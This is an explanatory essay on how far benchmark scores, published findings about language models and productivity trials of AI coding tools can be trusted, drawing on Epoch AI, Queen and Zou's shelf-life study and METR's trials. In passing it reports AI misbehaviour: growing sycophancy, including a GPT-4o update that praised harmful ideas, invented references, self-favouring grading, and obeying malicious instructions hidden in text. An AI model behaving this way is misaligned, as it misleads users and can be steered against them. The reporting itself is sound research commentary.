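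In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) gives the two reasons: some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

A test can reject a correct solution. Suppose the only description of the calendar fault is that the program shows the wrong weekday after 29 February. The programmer who originally repaired it put the new code in a function named "leap_offset", and the automatic test calls that function by name. A model that repairs the calendar perfectly but gives its function a different name fails the test, even though it could not have worked out the required name from the description.

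Contamination raises scores and bad tests lower them, but the two faults don't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different models differently. Suppose 50 of the 500 tasks have tests like the one for "leap_offset". A model that had never seen the original repairs could hardly score above 90%, however good it was. A model that had memorised them would know the names and could score 95%. Near the top of the scale, then, a model that is worse at programming might outscore a better one because it had memorised the repairs.

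Outsiders can look for such faults when the tasks and tests are public, as they are here, but publication also lets the answers into training data. FrontierMath keeps most of its problems private, so outsiders depend on Epoch AI to find the errors. In 2025 Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously assumed that the true figure was 10%. A related Epoch benchmark consists of unsolved problems, each with a custom-written program to check solutions. Two of its problems were removed in July 2026 because their checkers could not be trusted to recognise a correct solution.

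### Whether benchmarks measure what they are named for

Many researchers have a more basic objection. They argue that a test named after a broad ability, even one without errors, usually measures performance on a narrow set of tasks. The "SWE" in SWE-bench stands for "software engineering", but the benchmark tests only whether a system can patch faults that someone has already described. A software engineer also finds out what users want, designs new programs, and deals with the consequences of old decisions. Similarly, Adamczewski and Bloom say that their own test measures the ability to solve problems, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is harder.

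Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. Ranking first on that index therefore did not mean that a model could do a researcher's job, at least at Epoch.

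A test can be useful without capturing a whole ability. A driving test doesn't cover every road, but people who fail it badly are usually worse drivers than those who pass. Some evidence suggests that AI benchmarks work this way. Epoch sorted the FrontierMath problems into difficulty levels in advance, and models solve more of those at the lower levels, as they should if the test measures something like mathematical skill.

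Scoring each field separately also answers part of the objection. Epoch's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra came first on the combined index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics tests but scored 164 on the software tests, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A programmer choosing between the two models would have learned more from the software scores than from the combined ones, though neither cover everything a programmer does.

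If two models take the same test under the same conditions and one does much better, that is decent evidence that it is better at similar tasks. But a high score doesn't show that a model can do a whole job, though announcements tend to imply that it does. When Astra nearly completed the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the organisers, according to MindStudio, called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it was not proof of general intelligence.

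Hong's test is closer to a job than most benchmarks are, but it too is a sample of tasks, all from one research organisation. A model that falls short on it might still do an accountant's work well, but somebody would have to test it on that work to find out.

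## Repeating published findings on newer models

Suppose a librarian wants to know whether students can trust the references that ChatGPT gives them. She finds a peer-reviewed study, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023), which reports that 55% of the references were to works that do not exist. The study was careful, but it tested GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in April 2023, and her students use models that came out years later. Somebody has to repeat the test on those models to learn whether the result still holds.

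### How the shelf-life study worked

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) tested 50 widely cited findings about large language models (LLMs) on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. The models ranged from small to large, and some were open-weight. The original papers dated from late 2022 to late 2025, according to Gubailovsky's Russian news report on the study, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

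For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same set-up on all 20 models and measured how large the effect was in each. They then fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with the models' release dates. The line's value for 30 September 2026, compared with the effect in the original paper, gives the relative effect size, e. When the effect is a simple failure rate, this is

e = rate on the trend line ÷ rate in the original paper

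An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if e is 0.2 or less. They classify the rest as weakened, persisting or strengthened.

### Invented references as a worked example

In April 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short papers on 42 topics, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit, each with at least five scholarly sources. They searched for every work it cited and counted a reference as real if they found a work with roughly the same title and authors, even if the journal or the year was wrong. GPT-3.5 gave 222 references, of which 121 were fabricated.

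In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, which used questions based on guidelines for orthopaedic surgeons, ChatGPT-5 fabricated 195 of 2,736 references, or 7.13%. The relative effect is 7.13 ÷ 55, or about 0.13, so by this figure the finding has expired. The figure is only illustrative, because the questions differed from those of 2023 and it comes from one model rather than a trend line. GPT-4, which Walters and Wilder also tested, fabricated 18% of its references. Its relative effect is 18 ÷ 55, or about 0.33, which is too high for the finding to count as expired.

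Queen and Zou sent the 2023 prompts to recent models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou classify the original finding, among others, as expired.

An expired finding can still matter to the librarian. The threshold here is 11%, a fifth of 55%. At that rate, if a model invents each reference independently, a list of ten has about a 69% chance (1 − 0.89¹⁰) of containing at least one invented work. The finding also covers only works that do not exist, and references to real works can contain errors too. In the orthopaedic study, fewer than half of ChatGPT-5's references were correct in every detail.

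The total number of invented references can rise even as the rate falls. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that non-existent references were increasing in published papers, usually spread across many papers with a few in each. If people ask for ten times as many references and the rate falls from 55% to 7%, the number of invented ones still goes up.

### Which findings lasted

| Verdict | Number of findings | Examples |
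|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, getting arithmetic wrong in bases other than ten, missing facts in the middle of a long text, inventing references, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Learning that A is B but not that B is A, failing questions that require combining two facts, inventing names of software packages, obeying malicious instructions hidden in a text |
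| Persisted or strengthened | 8 (16%) and 3 (6%) | Mostly preferences and judgment, such as a model's favouring its own work when it grades answers |

Most of the findings that no longer hold were failures at tasks that newer models can do. One finding reversed, in that models used to prefer AI-written abstracts to human-written ones, but the trend is now toward preferring the human-written ones.

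The three findings that strengthened were models' preference for their own work, praise that follows the user's stated preference, and uneven choices when a model is asked for a random number. Gubailovsky's headline, which translates as "AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more", is based on the second. But the evidence on flattery is mixed, because six of the eleven findings about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception no longer held, including models' tendency to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

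Gubailovsky gives an average life of about 16 months for the findings that expired, measured from publication to the date when the trend line fell to a fifth of the original effect. The other 28 findings have no end date yet, so the average for all 50 must be longer. Lifespans varied widely, with models no longer overthinking simple sums about six weeks after a paper described the habit, while their stereotype of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

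The share of expired findings also depends on when they are counted. A finding from late 2025 had less than a year to weaken or expire before September 2026, and some of the 17 weakened findings may expire with the next round of models.

### How far to trust the percentages

The 50 findings are not a random sample of what researchers have published about language models. People tend to cite striking results, and many of these describe embarrassing failures by the models. Less striking findings might last longer, or not as long. So 44% is the share of this list that expired, and a reader can't use it as the chance that some other paper is out of date. Even a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

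Some results chosen for being striking probably looked that way partly by luck, and such results tend to shrink when anyone repeats them, even on the same model. Queen and Zou carried out reproduction checks, but the best way to separate luck from progress is to rerun the original model, which is possible only while it is available.

Queen and Zou acknowledge that a finding can stop holding overall while the effect remains strong in some models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, shows how much individual models can differ from a trend. Naser asked ten models for references in four academic fields and looked up those references in three databases. The test included an older and a newer small model from each of two companies.

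| Company | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini, 45.3% fabricated | GPT-5-mini, 11.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3.5, 48.8% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 56.8% |
| Average of the two | 47% | 34% |

The average fell by 13 points, although Anthropic's newer model did worse than its older one. Compared with the 55% rate in 2023, GPT-5-mini has a relative effect of 0.21, just above the threshold, while Haiku 4.5 has 1.03, so its users would have gained nothing from the downward trend. These rates are probably a little too high, because a second check found that eight of 75 references Naser's program had marked as fabricated were real. The rates also describe cheaper models that are older than the best ones in Queen and Zou's study.

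In Naser's test, every model's fabrication rate was 12 to 24 percentage points higher when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. A replication that changed the prompt could therefore make a model look much better or worse than its predecessor.

**Training against famous failures.** Developers read these papers too. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, said in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". The best-known failure was miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model trained to fix this might learn to count letters, or only that the answer for "strawberry" is three. Either model would pass the original test, but only the one that learned to count would get an unfamiliar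 word right.

Queen and Zou reused the original set-ups, which makes the comparison with each paper fair. But those prompts and examples have been public for years, so developers are most likely to have trained on them. Fresh examples of the same task would help show whether a failure has been fixed or the model has memorised the answers. This matters to the librarian because her students will not ask about the 42 topics from 2023.

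A well-known failure doesn't always get fixed, however. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that it praised even their harmful ideas. That failure was among the most publicized, yet the tendency to praise what the user likes was one of the three effects that grew.

Contamination can also occur without deliberate training for the test. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 papers submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference from their titles alone, while the older Opus 4.6 recognised one. Neither Opus 5.5 nor the related model Fable 5.2 claimed to know any of 20 invented titles. If researchers used those 60 papers to repeat an old experiment on AI peer review, Opus 5.5 might do better because it remembered the papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised none of the 60, so the risk varies by model.

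An old test can also be unfair to a newer model. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular tests of factual knowledge and found that a considerable portion of the questions had gone out of date. If a question asks who leads a country and the answer key names someone who has since left office, the test penalizes a newer model for correctly naming the current leader.

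### Results that are old on publication

By the time many findings are published, the models tested have been succeeded by newer ones. In February 2026 Axios discussed a new Oxford study in which people used AI to diagnose themselves in invented medical scenarios. The participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but by then ChatGPT ran on GPT-5.2. A study led by a Brown University researcher found that AI therapy might breach ethical standards, but it had tested models as old as GPT-3. Finlayson said that new AI research can have "a very short shelf life".

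*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a commentary on Queen and Zou, describes a later case. In April 2026 the journal PLOS One published a paper concluding that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on some kinds of exam question. The AI was GPT-4o, from 2024. The journal had received the paper in December 2025, so peer review and production account for only about four months of the delay. Turner finds no fault with the design, and the paper acknowledges the limitation, but a reader who saw only the conclusion would think it applied to AI in general.

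Commercial users switch much faster. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a model's half-life is six weeks, based on figures from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Most of Vercel's AI traffic goes to models less than two months old. Its customers are software teams, who probably switch sooner than the public, but few journals could review a paper before such teams had moved on to newer models.

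Scientists keep using models for longer, but not for as long as they used to. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them. Use of models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of models from 2023 after about a year and a half. Part of this drop may come from the method. The data end in 2025, too early to capture a four-year peak for a 2023 model, and Trišović leaves out models whose use is still rising. The pattern did hold when she required a minimum age for the models.

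Turner proposes posting results before peer review, or perhaps skipping review for findings that would be out of date by the first round of revisions. Queen and Zou published on their own website about a month after the date of their estimates. The drawback is that no referee has examined the work first. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that peer-reviewed studies are necessary because the only other checks on AI development are inside the companies. Posting first and reviewing later would address most of both concerns, as long as readers know whether a paper has been reviewed yet.

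### Improvement also needs evidence

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, warns against dismissing a study of an old model on the assumption that newer ones must be better. He uses the Oxford study as his example. Participants with GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in 42% to 54% of cases, and those with the other two models did no better. A control group without the chatbots, who could use a search engine, managed 55% to 67%. Participants might have done better with GPT-5.4, the current model when Reiter wrote, but he insists that anyone who says so must support it with "solid experimental data".

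The study's details give a reason for his caution. All three models did much better when the researchers gave them the scenario directly than when participants described it. The models had enough medical knowledge, and much of the trouble came from the conversation. A newer model that knows more medicine wouldn't necessarily be better at asking a worried person the right questions. The same burden of proof applies to anyone who dismisses the 2025 trial that found developers were slower with AI, or the argument that AI can't be speeding up programmers because so few new apps have appeared.

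Reiter thinks that comparisons between particular models become outdated within months, but that insights into what models as a group get wrong last longer. Queen and Zou's results only partly support this. Some shared weaknesses, such as trouble with questions that require combining two facts, persisted in a milder form. But miscounting letters, which was also common to many models, has largely disappeared. A shared failure is more likely to be a lasting limit than one model's mistake, but it still needs to be retested on newer models.

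### Withdrawn and changed models

Testing a newer model cannot show whether the original result was correct. Checking the 55% from 2023 requires GPT-3.5, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it at any time. On 21 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end access to its programming model Codex within days. The 2023 paper *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* had just tested Codex, and it calls those results "nearly impossible to replicate".

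Models used in published studies now routinely become unavailable. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models named in the study no longer responded on 17 August 2026. One was Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. The service used in the study has dropped it, but anyone with a copy of its weights and a suitable computer can still run it. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model.

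When a company announces a model's shutdown in advance, researchers can repeat earlier tests before the model goes offline. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) revisits a study of whether AI can find security flaws in programs that run on blockchains. The original study used three versions of GPT that OpenAI planned to shut down in 2026. The replication repeats the test with the same prompts, data and measures before moving to other families of models, so any difference in results at the first step can't be due to the new models.

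A model that stays available may change under the same name. In 2023 Zou and two other researchers reported that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had changed within three months, and many people concluded that ChatGPT was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence in the work that the models had lost any ability. They responded differently to certain prompts, and slightly rewording those prompts restored the earlier performance. An outsider who repeats a test with the old prompt can therefore mistake a change in behaviour for a loss of ability.

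Outsiders can check whether a model changes after its release if they start testing early. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, NinjaHawk (2026) put the same 78 questions to Claude Opus 5.5 every day, beginning about two and a half days after its release. The questions came from a pool of 2,336, most of which the model always got right or always got wrong. NinjaHawk chose ones it sometimes got right, because these would reveal a small change. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. The final drop of 1.5 points has a standard error of 1.8, so the results rule out a fall of much more than 5 points on these questions, but are compatible with a smaller fall or a rise of up to about 2 points.

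How much a model's withdrawal or update matters depends on what the researchers used the model for. *The Hidden Methodological Layer* (2026), a review of software engineering research, points out that a change of model may hardly affect the conclusions if the model only sorted data into categories and the researchers checked its labels against a reliable source. A change affects the conclusions directly if they are about the model itself.

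Saved outputs preserve part of the evidence after a model is no longer available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* audits its authors' own earlier results. Only one of the seven claims and assumptions they re-examined remained strongly supported. They found every failure without collecting new data, and they published the raw outputs and every script. An outsider with the same files could therefore have found those failures too, even for models that are no longer available.

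## Controlled experiments on productivity

Every productivity claim needs a comparison with work done without AI, which saved outputs don't provide. Epoch AI's figures on the work of 41 contributors to a software project also lack this comparison. The figures suggest that AI helped, but Epoch says they "fall short of causal evidence" because it doesn't know how long an engineer without AI would have taken.

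A programmer's own records can't show whether AI makes her faster, because she decides when to use it. Suppose she uses AI for small repairs, which take her an hour, and does large ones by hand, which take her eight. Her records would make work with AI look eight times as fast even if AI made no difference. If she instead used AI only when she was stuck, it would look slow.

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers can toss a coin for each task to decide whether a worker uses AI, rather than letting her choose. Over many tasks, the mix of easy and hard work tends to be similar with and without AI, so a clear difference in average time is probably due to the AI. Researchers can also toss the coin for each person, so that some people have AI for all their work and others for none of it.

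### METR's 2025 trial

The best-known trial of AI programming tools found that they made people slower. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial with tools from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in large public software projects. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

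Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as repairing a fault or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random, with equal odds, whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, the code editor from the company behind FastRender, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was forbidden, the developer could still use a search engine. Developers usually recorded their screens, sent the finished work to the project for its normal review, and reported their hours, including any spent on corrections after the review. METR paid them $150 an hour.

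Defining the tasks before the coin toss made the result harder to inflate. AI can write longer code that does the same job, and people who use it may split one piece of work into several submissions. Counting lines or submissions would then show a gain where there was none. Becker and colleagues measured the change in the time a task took:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

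S is the percentage change in the time a task takes when AI is used, so if AI halves the time, S is −50%. The trial's estimate was +19%, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from +2% to +39%.

The raw averages gave a larger slowdown of 34%. The developers' forecasts, made before the coin toss, showed that the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate corrects for this. Other ways of calculating the effect gave similar slowdowns.

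Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts made less accurate predictions. On average, 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, where 1 would be a perfect match. But they were wrong about whether AI was saving them time, even after many hours of using it. This gives an outside observer good reason to doubt self-reports of large gains, such as the threefold median increase in speed in a survey by METR (2026).

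The slowdown is puzzling because the developers didn't have to use AI and could have stopped if they noticed it was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues think the developers overused it because they were too optimistic about it. In the screen recordings, developers spent less time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and one developer lost at least an hour on a task before throwing away everything the AI had written.

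The developers' knowledge of their projects also seems to have mattered. They lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best, and several said the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line of code had to stay because of older data. One developer, working with a tool he had never used, thought AI had saved him three hours. These explanations are tentative, since 246 tasks are too few to divide into many small groups.

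The sample was small, at sixteen people, and they necessarily knew when they were using AI. Some said that taking part led them to use it more than was sensible. They also timed themselves, although other measures of time gave similar results. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings.

The trial is good evidence about experts working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned that it did not show that AI slowed down most programmers, or even all 16 in the trial. They thought AI might already speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon help in the setting they tested.

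### Why METR distrusted its follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a wider range of projects. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the original 16, and over 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial had given "an unreliable signal". The table shows METR's published estimates (2026), where a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

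| Developers | Tools | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten who returned | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR called the new results "a speedup of -18%" and "-4%", and the minus signs seem to have confused people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, says the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", but it had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, warns about posts that make the opposite mistake and present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Even if the figure were reliable, finishing a task in 18% less time would mean finishing about 22% more tasks per hour (1 ÷ 0.82).

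Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. The returning developers' interval barely overlaps with the original one, which suggests that something changed. But six of the original developers did not take part, and those six were not chosen at random.

METR's main worry was that the study was missing some developers and tasks. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

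Other problems arose after the coin toss. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some said the quality of their work depended on whether they could use AI.

Timing tasks had also become harder, because some developers now ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour, and reports an hour for each of the three tasks they finish, the trial records three hours of work instead of one.

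### How withheld tasks hide a gain

One participant told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand. A hypothetical developer with ten tasks, two of them of this kind, illustrates how this affects the result.

| Tasks | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 8 × 5 = 40 | 8 × 4.5 = 36 | 10% |
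| Two tasks that suit AI | 2 × 20 = 40 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 90% |
| All ten | 80 | 40 | 50% |

AI halves the developer's total working time, from 80 hours to 40. If she withholds the two tasks that suit AI, the trial will measure only the other eight and find a saving of about 10%. The coin toss is still fair, and 10% is correct for the tasks she submitted. Recruiting a thousand developers who did the same would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 50%.

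The measured average gain is also too low for developers in general if those who gain most from AI refuse to join the study. Unfinished tasks can have a similar effect. If a developer gives up on a 20-hour task because she can't use AI, the times for work by hand leave out that task, which makes work by hand look faster than it is.

METR concluded that its estimates probably understated the speedup from AI, and that developers were likely getting a larger speedup in early 2026 than a year earlier. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI would have helped a lot on the missing tasks. The developers who withheld those tasks believed it would, but developers in the first trial had misjudged how much AI helped them. Their refusals are good evidence that they wanted to work with AI, but weaker evidence of how much time it saved them.

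*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data to estimate how much the missing tasks and people might matter. The overall speedup was about 6% in METR's data and 20% after adjusting for both kinds of selection. However, the analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favoured a large speedup and did not offer 20% as a best guess.

### Trials that found gains

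Several randomized trials have found that AI helps. In an early one, Sida Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, finished 55.8% faster than those without it. Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

Random assignment makes it hard for a sponsor to bias the comparison, but the sponsor can still choose the task. Becker and colleagues object that writing a simple web server is unlike most software work, and that the models' training data contains a great deal of similar code. A programmer who writes such servers from scratch might well see a large gain, but would be unlikely to see the same gain when repairing a ten-year-old project.

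Zheyuan Cui and colleagues analysed a larger set of experiments on ordinary work, covering 4,867 developers at three companies, which *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) identifies as Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 firm. The companies ran the trials themselves, giving Copilot to a random selection of their developers. On average, those who used it completed 26% more tasks. Most of the gain was among junior developers, and senior developers who knew their code well showed little or none. Another analysis by Cui and colleagues, cited in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), estimated that weekly pull requests (submitted code changes) rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft but by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

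These results conflict with METR's first trial less than the headline figures suggest. METR had recruited the kind of developers who gained least in the company trials. The company trials also counted submissions, which can rise if people divide their work into smaller pieces. However, the company trials included hundreds of times as many people as METR's.

The measured effect of AI on productivity can depend on which outcome researchers count. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes an experiment on social scientists who had not yet adopted AI coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of access to its own product, Claude Code, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

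It is therefore fair to say that AI helps social scientists start more projects, but not that it helps them publish more. Six months may be too short to see an effect on papers, since social scientists often take longer than that to finish one. The extra projects might become papers later, or the researchers might abandon them. The finding that output stayed the same is easier to believe because Anthropic, which paid for the trial and sells the product, had no obvious interest in that result.

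In the control group, 35% used AI for data analysis, compared with 42% of the group with access. The trial therefore measured the effect of giving free access to a coding agent to researchers who may already use some AI. The effect of working with an agent every day could be larger.

Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents, and they produced more research than those who had not. Researchers who try new tools early may also be more energetic, better funded or further along with their projects. Without the trial, a reader might have credited the agents with a difference that these other factors could explain.

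| Trial | Participants and work | AI tool | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Developers writing a basic web server | GitHub Copilot | Speed | 55.8% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers, ordinary work | GitHub Copilot | Completed tasks | 26% more |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experts, their own projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Time per task | 19% longer |
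| Anthropic | Social scientists new to coding agents | Claude Code in 2026 | Projects started, and papers submitted or posted | 14% more projects, no more papers |

Newer tools don't guarantee a gain. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports that, in two days of tests at a company, an AI agent did not help developers complete more tasks, work faster or produce software that worked better. This surprised the researchers, whose earlier tests had shown that a language model could perform key steps of these tasks. The agent did worst on the tasks closest to those earlier tests. The researchers attributed much of this to the developers' inexperience with agents, and the gap in code quality narrowed between the two days. A short trial may therefore miss gains that come with practice.

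A trial that ends when the code works can miss later problems. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people with coding agents did better at their initial task than people without them, but understood their code less well. They did no better when they had to extend the code, yet they still preferred the agents. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a randomized trial of 52 developers, also found lower comprehension with AI, except among those who used it for explanations instead of having it do the work. These findings probably matter more to a manager whose team has to maintain the code for ten years than to one who needs a single working script.

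*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used non-randomized data from 718 firms and found a gap between increases in code and increases in finished work. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, with a typical study using about five.

The more measures a study tests, the more likely it is that at least one will show an effect by chance, just as repeated attempts at a proof make a lucky success more likely. If AI has no effect and a study tests five unrelated measures, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. A reader can guard against this by checking whether the researchers named their main measure before they saw the results.

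### Trials without an AI-free group

If people refuse to work without AI, experimenters have to change the design. METR considered shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to accept the rule. It also considered tossing the coin for each developer instead of each task. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part, since they might lose AI for the whole trial. Giving everyone the same task would stop developers from withholding tasks, but the chosen task may not resemble ordinary work, which was also the objection to the web server task.

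METR has since tried a design in which everyone has AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program gives a language model extra training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which METR describes as a 1.8-fold speedup (8 ÷ 4.4).

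Nobody had to give up AI, which removed one reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot only compared one model with another, so it doesn't show how much either helped compared with working without AI. If people worked 1.5 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI, they worked 2.7 times as fast with Fable 5. If Opus 4.6 instead made the task take 19% longer, as the 2025 tools did in METR's first trial, the figure for Fable 5 would be only about 1.5. The pilot also used a single task with a clear numerical goal, and an agent can measure its own progress on such a task more easily than on most office work.

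The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes estimating how long a task would take a person without AI, such as 80 hours for a simple program that runs JavaScript, and then timing someone doing it with the latest model. The author puts the cost at roughly $10,000 for each new model, assuming 50 tasks that take about an hour each with AI. That is cheap enough to repeat often, but any error in the estimate carries over to the result. If the 80 hours should have been 40, the calculated gain would be twice the true one, and timing more people with AI would not reveal the mistake.

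## Productivity claims against public data on software

Researchers struggle to find programmers who will work without AI for an experiment, but anyone can count published software. Apple's App Store shows when each app first appeared, as do many other stores and registries. In September 2025 the programmer Mike Judge used counts like these to argue that AI was not making developers much more productive. If it were, he reasoned, there would be a flood of "shovelware", software made quickly with little care for quality.

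Judge (2025) concluded in *Where's the Shovelware?*, "Nobody is shipping more than before." He called his charts of new software releases worldwide "flat at best" and could not tell from them when AI coding tools had become popular.

### What the missing apps could show

Judge tests the claims about AI by looking for a consequence they would have if true. The charts should have risen steeply if AI multiplied developers' output, most developers used it, they put the time saved into more software, and they published that software where the charts would count it. The charts had not risen steeply, but this shows only that at least one of the four conditions failed, not necessarily the first.

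Judge assumed the tools were widely used. Searls replied in *I've got your shovelware right here* that only early adopters were using coding agents, and mentioned a team with unlimited access to Anthropic's models in which nobody had used the account all August. Low use matters because the charts show totals. If one developer in ten doubles her output and the other nine produce the same amount as before, the total rises by only 10%.

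Faster development also may not lead to more new apps, because a team might instead improve an app it already has, go home earlier, or do the same work with fewer people. The number of new apps depends on much besides developers' speed. It fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, according to estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower published in the technology news site The Information, although developers' productivity surely did not halve in that time.

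Much software never reaches a public store, including systems companies write for their own staff and small tools people write for themselves. In *The shovelware cometh*, Walker wonders how many people keep what they built with AI to themselves because they don't understand it and fear being asked about it. Nobody knows how much private software there is, so flat public counts can't rule out a hidden surge, but this reply doesn't show that there was one.

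The dates were a bigger problem for Judge. Searls pointed out that much of the data stopped around March or April 2025, when he thinks AI coding tools became worth using. Anthropic had released Claude Code as a limited preview that February and made it widely available in May. OpenAI released a preview of Codex in May and made it widely available in October. Judge was therefore mostly testing older tools, which completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat window.

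Searls also argued that one developer finishing one project faster with AI is enough to show that the tools work. That would prove that AI can speed up a project, provided someone could establish how long the project would have taken without it. But Judge was disputing claims about developers in general, and his charts were fair evidence against those. They make it hard to believe that most developers had become several times as productive by early 2025 and were publishing the results. They don't rule out that some developers were publishing more, because the total could stay flat if others published less.

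### The apps arrive

The number of new apps then rose quickly. The table gives Sensor Tower's estimates for the App Store. The first two come from The Information, and the third comes from The New York Times, as cited in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026).

| Period | New apps | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Nearly 600,000 | +30% |
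| January to March 2026 | 235,800 | +84% |
| January to June 2026 | About 560,000 | About +100% |

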